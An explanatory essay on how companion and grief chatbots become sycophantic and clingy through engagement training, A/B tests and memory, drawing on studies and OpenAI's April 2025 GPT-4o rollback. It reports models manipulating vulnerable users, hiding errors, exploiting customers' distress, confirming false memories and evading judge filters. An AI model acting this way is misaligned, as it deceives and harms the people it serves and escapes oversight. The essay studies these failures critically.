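The filters failed for different reasons. In therapy-talk, the judge caught most of the blatant cases, but training on the borderline conversations that remained was enough to produce the same habit. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the subtle steering, even though the team had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

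A judge looking for harm would have an even harder time with the simulated mother, since one reply that calls her daughter "darling" is harmless. The judge would need many replies to compare, along with a record of how the real mother talked.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When the researchers had a trained therapy model write down its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always included a justification of the harmful encouragement as good for the user. This may not be how the model arrived at its replies, but a reviewer who took it at face value would see only concern for the user.

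### From simulated users to real ones

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had told some of them to reward bad advice. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The chatbot was small by current standards. The team found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights, but those are old now too. The study shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and target a receptive minority when one exists, but it can't show how many real users would reward such replies.

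*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real users. It analyses more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values.

Ratings were well below average when the text showed that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, often because the user expressed regret. But ratings stayed above average when the text showed that a user had adopted a false belief, perhaps because people don't know when their beliefs are false. A company that trained on these ratings would learn about the mistakes users notice but could reinforce the ones they don't.

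Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so the ratings can't show that a user would have preferred a harmful reply to a better answer to the same message. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, well below 2%. However, vulnerable people don't necessarily reward harmful replies, and companion apps probably attract more of them than a general assistant does.

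Newer models can also use a person's distress against them with no special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote the option the model would not normally recommend. Twelve used customers' distress or money worries to push it. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased the share of replies that exploited a customer's state of mind by 6.7 percentage points more when the customer was anxious than when the customer was calm. For customers short of money, the figure was 10.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception and pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

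In that experiment, the behaviour came from one sentence of instructions. A companion company that told its characters to keep people talking might get similar behaviour, though the researchers didn't test this. They did look for an effect among customers who said they had nobody to talk things through with, and found none, so loneliness may not have the same effect as anxiety.

### Drift within one conversation

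Training changes a character when the company releases a new version. Two faster processes can change it without altering the model's weights: the model adapts to the current conversation, and software retrieves what it has stored about the user. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes these processes from each other and from changes to the weights.

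A character can drift within a single conversation because each new message adds to the text the model reads. A one-line description such as "reserved, dry, keen on her garden" may be followed by several pages about the user's grief. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

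*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured drift inside three newer open models. The researchers had each model play up to 275 characters and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing a reply. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at the near end of this scale, and ghosts and bards were at the far end. The researchers then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages in which the user revealed something painful were among those that moved them furthest.

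Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position on the scale depended mainly on what the user had just written. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. These measurements only partly support the idea of steady movement in one direction, which the word "drift" suggests. If a grief bot behaves the same way, the simulated mother would become more comforting while her daughter talked about the funeral and might recover some of her dryness when they talked about tomatoes.

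Moving away from the default didn't always cause harm, but it made harm more likely. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers limited the movement by keeping the activations from falling below a set point on the scale. On prompts designed to provoke harmful replies through role-play, this reduced such replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

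That remedy might not suit a grief bot. The simulated mother is also a character, and her manner may differ from the default assistant's. In Llama, the default was closest to traits such as patient, generous and supportive, so holding her near it could make her kinder than the real woman. The company would need to find where the real mother's manner falls on the scale and keep the simulation there. Nobody appears to have tried this with a simulation of a real person.

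If the daughter begins a new conversation the next evening, the mother starts again from her description. In an app that keeps one continuous conversation, yesterday's messages may still be in the model's input, so the warmth can carry over.

### Adaptation through memory

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of stored memory with 38 American students, who used a chatbot for everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the poster might be at fault.

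Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
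| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Surprisingly, a short profile had more effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the profile, may have led the models to agree more. Length alone also had some effect, since unrelated conversations of the same length made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. The students mostly asked about coursework and everyday life, so the size of these effects could be quite different for people who confide in a companion every night.

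Suppose the daughter's profile says she has found criticism hard since the funeral. She describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was wrong. Her real mother would have told her to ring her sister and apologise, but the simulated mother might take her side, even if the company had never trained it on anyone's engagement.

Memory can also lead a model to agree with a user's false account of the past. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, includes questions about plausible events that the chatbot has no record of, to see whether it will confirm them. If the daughter writes "Remember how you held my hand at the hospital?" and her mother was never there, an agreeable simulation might say it remembers, leaving the daughter with a comforting but false memory.

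A chatbot can become less attentive the longer someone uses it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* includes a four-week study of 110 people who talked weekly to GPT-4.1 with memory switched on. When participants described inner distress, the estimated chance that the model replied with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while it more often set limits or referred them to outside help. This is nearly the opposite of clinging, but GPT-4.1 is a general model and the study gave it minimal instructions.

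The same study compared users by how strongly they had already bonded with AI companions. Strongly bonded users who asked GPT-4.1 for help got more expressions of care and less advice than other users. On Replika, by contrast, strongly bonded users got more advice when something had upset them. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory because some of the groups were small.

Memory can also keep the likeness accurate. If the daughter says "Mum never called me darling" and the software saves it, the correction applies only to the simulation of her mother and can carry over to a new release. Feedback used to train a shared model would mix her objection with other users' reactions.

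The daughter could roughly work out which process had changed her mother. If the warmth disappeared in a new conversation, it probably came from drift. If it disappeared only after she cleared the saved memories, they were the likely cause. If it survived both, the company had probably changed the weights or the instructions. Unlike drift or saved memories, training can affect a new user from the first reply. A newly bereaved woman who wrote like earlier comfort-seekers could meet an affectionate version of her reserved mother before she had given the company any feedback.

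### When the system changes what people want

In the examples so far, the chatbot has adapted to users whose tastes stayed the same. A system can also earn more reward by changing the users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender that has to predict what people will click. It can get better at predicting, or it can make its users more predictable, either by driving some of them away, as in the earlier example of the changing audience, or by changing what those who stay like.

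A learning system may not use this opportunity if its reward covers only the next click. Krueger and colleagues found that this could change when they ran several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with altered copies of the best. In a simulated news service, this produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests, although each learner's goal stayed the same. A company does something similar when it runs an A/B test and keeps whichever chatbot has the best month-long retention. Even if training rewards only the next message, the test can favour a version that changes people over the month.

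The researchers also moved the learners between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit later from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news simulation. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard learning algorithm also learned to make recommendations that shifted simulated users' preferences.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why this can happen when a system is rewarded according to what people want at each moment. In simplified form, the total reward is:

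total = *R*(reply 1, judged by *θ*₁) + *R*(reply 2, judged by *θ*₂) + …

Here *θ* stands for the user's state of mind, including her tastes, beliefs and mood. A reply can change the next *θ*, so a reply that the user dislikes now may be worth giving if it makes her easier to please later.

Suppose the daughter finds an affectionate mother off-putting at first and sends her two fewer messages an evening than she would send a reserved one. After ten evenings she gets used to the affection and starts sending one more message an evening instead. The affectionate version is 20 messages behind after ten evenings, level after 30 and 60 ahead after 90. A reward covering three months would therefore favour changing the daughter's taste, while a reward covering only one evening would favour the reserved mother at the start and so leave her taste unchanged.

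Optimizing over a longer period discourages hooks that drive people away, but it also rewards changing people slowly, which complicates the earlier advice about goodbyes. Carroll and colleagues treat the length of the period as a useful but imperfect control, since shorter periods can encourage other kinds of influence.

Another option is to judge the system's behavior by what the user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man who approves of his own unhealthy thinking, and keeps encouraging that thinking even though he would eventually have come to question it. Likewise, a simulated mother that learned what her daughter wanted in the first weeks after the funeral could keep giving the same reassurance long after the daughter would otherwise have needed less of it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which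 preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that people might object to or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

The evidence that chatbots learn to change people in this way is weak. Williams and colleagues called their result "feedback gaming" because the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. The action-advice setting comes closest to showing such change, since the chatbot learned to steer people into risky choices that improved its later ratings, but the researchers had built the link between those choices and ratings into the simulation. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase much, which they attributed to unstable training.

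Research on real people has so far covered only parts of the process. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. This suggests chatbots can change people, but not that any system learned to do so because training rewarded it. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations became more common during 2025 among Claude conversations that users rated, and listed feedback between new models and their users as one possible reason. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

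A companion company could test part of this by randomly giving new users a reserved or an affectionate version of a character for three months, then letting everyone choose between the two. If those who started with the affectionate version chose it more often than the others did, even after the company accounted for people who quit, the product had probably changed what they wanted. The daughter might be among them and might sincerely say that she prefers her mother this way.

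## How this happens without anyone intending harm

A companion can become warmer and harder to leave even if nobody at the company wants to falsify a dead woman's character or keep her daughter talking all night. The company only has to produce different versions, rank them by some score, base the next versions on the winner, and repeat. If affection raises the score, the product will tend to become more affectionate.

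Suppose a company builds four versions of its chatbot every month. The engineers give one a better memory, make another faster, improve the jokes in a third and train the fourth on more recent conversations. The four also differ slightly in how affectionate they are, but nobody has checked this. The company releases the version that keeps the most users and builds the next four from it. If affection helps retention even a little, the winners will on average be slightly more affectionate than the versions they beat. After a year, the simulated mother may be a little more affectionate, even though the company recorded all twelve of its decisions as being about things like memory, speed and jokes.

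This harm can happen without malice, but that doesn't rule out malice in any given case, because a company that wanted to trap its users could run exactly the same tests.

### The people involved

The daughter presses thumbs-up because a reply comforted her on a bad night, without meaning to change how her simulated mother talks in future. Other users have serious reasons for liking affirmation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often valued replies that others found sycophantic. By a rough count using word lists, about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about such behaviour and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. When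 users share a model, ratings from people who like affirmation also shape the replies given to people who can't stand flattery.

Engineers usually have a sensible reason for trying to raise a measurement. Meta's team trained on heart reactions because it wanted to serve ordinary users, not just please paid annotators. But the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues also noted that users, not researchers, define this signal, which makes it harder for engineers to work out what a model has learned from it.

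A manager then sees the test results. Releasing the version users preferred is much easier to justify than rejecting it because a colleague finds its tone slightly wrong.

On character platforms, users do some of the selecting. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot all display each published character's usage and ratings, and pay creators in virtual currency for popular ones. Linky also has a category for "yandere" characters, a type from Japanese fiction whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent. A creator who sees a possessive boyfriend near the top of the list may write another one, so clingy characters can become more common without any retraining.

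A company that makes its characters more reserved may lose comfort-seeking users to competitors. But flattery can also drive users away. Some people in the study by Noshin and colleagues had left ChatGPT because it agreed with everything, and one praised the rival chatbot Grok for calling an offensive joke rude. Competition therefore favours warmth only where being reserved loses more users than gushing does, which is more likely on a companion app than on an assistant that people use for work.

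### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is ChatGPT. OpenAI published two explanations of what happened. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI hadn't always paid much attention to usage. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

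For the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

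An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.10 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward scores the flattering reply 0.30 higher. If the thumbs-up reward has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, flattery wins when:

0.30*w* > 0.10(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 0.25

Suppose the weight starts at 0.15 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.08. Either change alone raises it to 0.23, where training still favors honesty, but both together raise it to 0.31, where training favors flattery. Each team could test its own change properly and find nothing wrong.

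OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. However, the A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because the results OpenAI looked at included thumbs-up ratings, and a model that had learned to earn approval would do well on those.

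Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Managers chose the good test results over these doubts and released HH to everyone, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

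The accounts differ on how clear the warning had been. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had already identified sycophancy as a problem and set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

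The rollback also left some of the flattery in place. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. An unwanted trait can survive selection this way because it comes in the same version as something useful.

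The public caught HH's flattery quickly because the change was large and millions of people could post examples and compare them. When an AI simulates someone's mother, only a few relatives know how she talked, and they may never see one another's conversations with the simulation.

### The cooler model and the return of warmth

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two explanations, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second, OpenAI said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving hands-on testers more say, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle changes to a model, along with known limitations. Most importantly, it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests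 looked good.

These changes address what went wrong in April fairly directly. But OpenAI did not say how strong the testers' doubts would have to be, and a manager with good A/B test results might still decide that the doubts weren't strong enough.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder recounts. In October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could now choose a personality such as "friendly", "quirky" or "candid". That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever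 seen". An accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

Complaints about the cooler model also affected later ones. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had wanted GPT-4o back because they preferred its conversational style and needed time to move their work to another model. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure somewhat understates its appeal, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and couldn't choose it. Still, a small group evidently influenced models that far more people used.

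People who miss a warm chatbot are more likely to write to the company than people who are content with a cooler one. A company that responds to complaints, which is usually good practice, can therefore gradually make its chatbot warmer, for much the same reason as a company that trains on ratings.

Complaints continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Users had opposed the retirement partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI then presented GPT-5.3 Instant as directly reflecting users' feedback on tone and conversational flow. In October, supporters of GPT-4o were still asking the company to at least publish the model's weights, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). But users also protested in November when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). Some of the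 grief over GPT-4o may therefore have been about losing a familiar model, whatever its tone.

The return of warmth differs from the April mistake in that a user who picks "friendly" from a menu knows she has asked for it, whereas HH's users had received it in an update. But the menu doesn't determine how honest the friendly version will be, and experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth can lead to errors.

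### Are A/B tests strong enough to shape a persona?

One might doubt that a few product tests could produce a manner as complex as a clinging parent's. Choosing among *k* versions supplies at most log₂(*k*) bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A company that chose among four versions every month would supply at most two bits each time, or 24 bits a year, which is far too little to specify how a character should respond in thousands of situations.

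As with best-of-*N* selection, rare traits stay fairly rare. If one candidate version in 100 clings to its users, and clinging versions always win the test, a clinging version will win about 4% of tests among four candidates.

A formula that animal breeders use gives a rough idea of how far repeated tests could move a trait such as warmth:

average change per round = *ρ* × *i* × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of warmth among the versions, a measure of how much they typically differ. *ρ* is the correlation between warmth and the test score, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best candidate typically scores above the candidates' average. For four candidates whose scores follow a bell curve, *i* is about 1.03. Suppose the share of warm replies has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.3 with the score. Each round then adds about 0.6 points, and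 a year of monthly tests raises the share from 20% to about 27%, provided that each new batch varies as much as the last. In the earlier example, a single round of weight training raised the share to 83%.

The objection holds for A/B tests alone, at least with numbers like these. But companies also train on users' behaviour, which supplies far more information. Meta trained its reward model for hearts on a million labelled conversations, 10% of which had received a heart. A yes-or-no label with that split carries at most 0.47 bits, so the whole set carries at most about 470,000 bits. Much of that must be noise or repetition, but even a thousandth of it would be nearly twenty times what the monthly tests supply in a year.

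Training also involves many more choices than a product test. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps, each with 128 prompts and four drafts per prompt. In total, roughly five million drafts were scored for helpfulness, safety or hearts. The live test at the end compared three models.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how much the candidates differ. A single choice between HH and a more restrained version changed how ChatGPT talked to hundreds of millions of people. If training on thumbs-up ratings has already made half the candidates flattering, and users prefer those, the one they like most out of four will be flattering 94% of the time. Training produces most of the change in this example, and developers then keep it because of the A/B test. OpenAI's account of April 2025 fits this pattern, although the company changed several things at once and has not published how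 much each contributed.

A reward model can even stand in for the live test. When Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's assistant on 10,000 fixed prompts, the average predicted rate of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. They suggested using such scores, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to stop bad versions before release, but warned that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict. A company that relies on this screening will therefore find it easiest to select for whatever pleases people immediately.

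### What companies design and what they can foresee

A gradual change in tone is more likely to be accidental than the layout of a subscription page. Rauh and colleagues examined five companion apps for dark patterns, which they defined as interfaces that manipulate choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it. One researcher followed a script through sign-up, ordinary use, payment and cancellation, and others annotated the recordings. They found many dark patterns in all five apps.

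| App | Unclear, missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices |
|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 |

The team recorded another 89 instances that fit neither group. Annotators disagreed about 12% of these, often over whether an ordinary sales technique had become manipulative. The totals don't rank the apps by harm, since a large "subscribe" button and a false claim about the character's memory each count as one instance.

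Many of the patterns use the relationship. Paradot notified the user that the character was forming memories, then showed a paywall when the user tried to read them. Replika displays the companion behind its subscription offers, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. Replika, Linky and Paradot award levels as the relationship progresses. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

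Somebody designed the levels and put the companion on the payment screen, presumably to increase use or sales. A language model didn't learn these features from romance novels. The designers may have thought of this as ordinary marketing, and A/B tests may have picked the final layout. The audit therefore can't establish that anyone wanted to hurt users, but it does show that some of the pressure on them comes from features any manager could see by opening the app. Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. They attribute such designs to the profit motive, which is a more convincing explanation for a payment screen than for a sentence that a model wrote.

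Some people in the industry also saw the danger early. In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's staff noticed that distressed people had come to depend on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there (not the Krueger of the recommender study described earlier), tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about the risks of companionship and emotional manipulation. Some said adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

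Any large company has employees who predicted whatever later went wrong and others who predicted things that never happened. A general warning about companion apps in 2020 doesn't mean anyone knew what HH would do in 2025. But the warnings about flattery were fairly specific. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's own rules for ChatGPT discouraged sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was still working on its own test when it released HH.

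### Who is responsible

Many of the ChatGPT users whom Noshin and colleagues studied thought OpenAI had deliberately made it flatter people to keep them engaged, while others called the flattery a by-product of training on human ratings. Both explanations can be partly right. A company may deliberately reward a model for winning users' approval because approval is good for business, without intending the flattery that results.

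Responsibility depends on what the company knew and what it could easily have found out. Suppose a simulated mother pleads with her daughter whenever the daughter tries to end a conversation. The company is malicious if it wants to keep the daughter there against her interests. It is indifferent if it doesn't wish her harm but knows about the pleading and leaves it in because retention is good. It is negligent if it doesn't know about the pleading but would have known if someone had read a few hundred goodbyes. It has made an honest error if it did read them, took other reasonable care and still missed the problem.

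Neither account of the HH release suggests malice, and the quick withdrawal counts in OpenAI's favour. The company may have made the wrong call in good faith, as it said, but negligence still describes the decision better than honest error does, because OpenAI knew of the risk, had no release test for it and had heard doubts from the people whose job was to judge the chatbot's tone.

Keeping GG is harder to judge, because by then the company knew that the model flattered people. If its leaders thought flattery was mainly an annoyance, keeping a version that was better at mathematics was an understandable compromise. If they realised that it could endanger vulnerable users, the decision looks closer to indifference. The published accounts don't show how seriously the leaders took that danger.

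Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as knowledge spreads. In 2023, a small company might reasonably have been surprised that training on users' approval produced flattery. That excuse has been much weaker since OpenAI published its explanation in May 2025. A companion company that now trains on ratings or continued conversation without ever checking for flattery or clinging is ignoring a failure that a much larger company has described in detail.

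The people involved don't share the responsibility equally. The daughter sees only her own conversations, so she can't know what her thumbs-up does in combination with millions of others. Character creators can see that a possessive boyfriend is popular, but not how he affects the people who talk to him. Engineers and testers know more and can warn managers, but Model Behavior did so and managers released HH anyway. Most of the responsibility belongs to those who choose the score and approve the release, because they can see the results for everyone and change them. Competition makes it harder for them to hold back, but they can still examine how the product affects users.

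A grief-bot company that rents its model from a larger developer can't control how the developer trains the model, but the company is still responsible for checking the likeness. The developer can test for flattery in general, but only the grief-bot company has the mother's letters to compare with what the bot says.

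## What comfort and heavy use do to the people who come back

If people return to things that do nothing for them or leave them worse off, a company that rewards its chatbot for bringing people back will build more of those things. The reward would be fairly harmless if people came back only to things that did them good. Retention figures would then also roughly measure users' welfare, and a simulated mother who grew warmer over the months would serve her users well, despite being a poor likeness.

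Researchers have run several large experiments on this, but most tested general chatbots on ordinary adults. The results therefore apply only loosely to regular users of companion apps, and even more loosely to a bereaved daughter.

### Relief from loneliness

The strongest evidence in favour of companions comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). They asked people how lonely they felt, had them spend 15 minutes on one of five activities, and asked again. The chatbot, called Jessie like the one in the later farewell experiments, ran on a version of GPT-3 and was told to be creative and very talkative.

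| How they spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before, out of 100 | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Jessie reduced loneliness about as much as a human partner did. The groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two, and the human partner was a stranger doing paid online tasks. But many people who open a companion app late at night have no friend they could call. For them, the fairer comparison is with the people in the last row, who sat alone with their thoughts and became lonelier.

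In another of the team's experiments, 314 people talked to a newer Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell after the conversation on all seven days, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7. On four of those days, they were also clearly less lonely afterwards than a control group that only filled in the questionnaire. But the relief didn't build up. Loneliness drifted down over the week in both groups, and in a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) describes the benefit as acute rather than durable.

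De Freitas and colleagues traced the relief mainly to feeling heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot conversed. Feeling heard doesn't require endearments. The daughter's real mother may have made her feel heard by asking about the dentist.

The same researchers found that lonely people talk for longer. Conversations with Cleverbot, one of the oldest chatbots, averaged 99 turns when somebody expressed loneliness and 48 when nobody did. That fits the earlier assumption that comfort-seekers write about twice as much as other users.

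Users often praise their AI companions. Nearly a fifth of 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, and those reviews averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the others. People the app has helped are more likely to write kind reviews, so the ratings can't show how often it helps. In a survey of student users by Maples and colleagues, which De Freitas cites, 3% said Replika had helped to keep them from suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, but a company that wanted to make its companion colder would have to think hard about those people.

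The review also covers an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly face to face, which may have given them an advantage.

### Mourners and the right to a comforting fiction

For *Remember You*, Yifan Li and Xingyu Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for at least a month. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and three had used Xingye. Most of these simulated parents and grandparents therefore ran on models whose makers also train them for many other purposes.

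One woman compared her simulated grandmother to a crutch "that can support me for a moment". Another had confided in a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend had told her to move on. A third felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she missed her grandmother terribly, she talked to the simulation and felt that her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real," she said, "but it made me feel so better."

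Her remark contains most of the case for leaving such users alone. An adult who knows the facts may decide that an hour of make-believe is worth having. We don't ask a widower who talks to his wife's photograph to prove that it improves his wellbeing. On this view, the daughter's wanting the simulation is reason enough for her to have it, even if it is far kinder than her real mother, and anyone who would take it away for her own good should give her a strong reason.

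Hatherley and colleagues draw on philosophers' accounts of this make-believe. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue that a mourner resumes the habits of intimacy she shared with the dead person, without believing that she has made contact. Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story compare the bot to an actor in participatory theatre, who improvises from a character sketch while the audience helps steer the play. But users don't always treat the bot as fiction. Rebecca Nolan was building a "Dadbot" of her late father when she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her hoped that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

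The autonomy argument is convincing for someone who chose the fiction, knows roughly what is in it and can stop when she likes. It is weaker if training changes the fiction after she chooses it. It also depends on her return being a sign that she still values the conversations, which an experiment with British adults gives some reason to doubt.

### Wanting without liking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship. They found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B that made the model joke, claim feelings and show a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to effusive. They randomly assigned 2,028 people to talk to one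 version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

| Measure | Lead of the relationship-seeking versions over the relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | 11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
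| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | 0.04 standard deviations (possibly chance) |

Participants found the friendlier chatbot less appealing over time but remained attached to it, and using it did not improve their health. A month with it had almost no effect on the average adult's emotional health. The trial was large enough that an effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely.

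Some people may have fared worse than the averages suggest. Using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one additional person with this pattern for every 23 people who used them. When people also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics, there was one additional case for every 11 people. The researchers call this pattern a sign of dependency, which goes a little beyond the evidence. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and that sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily access.

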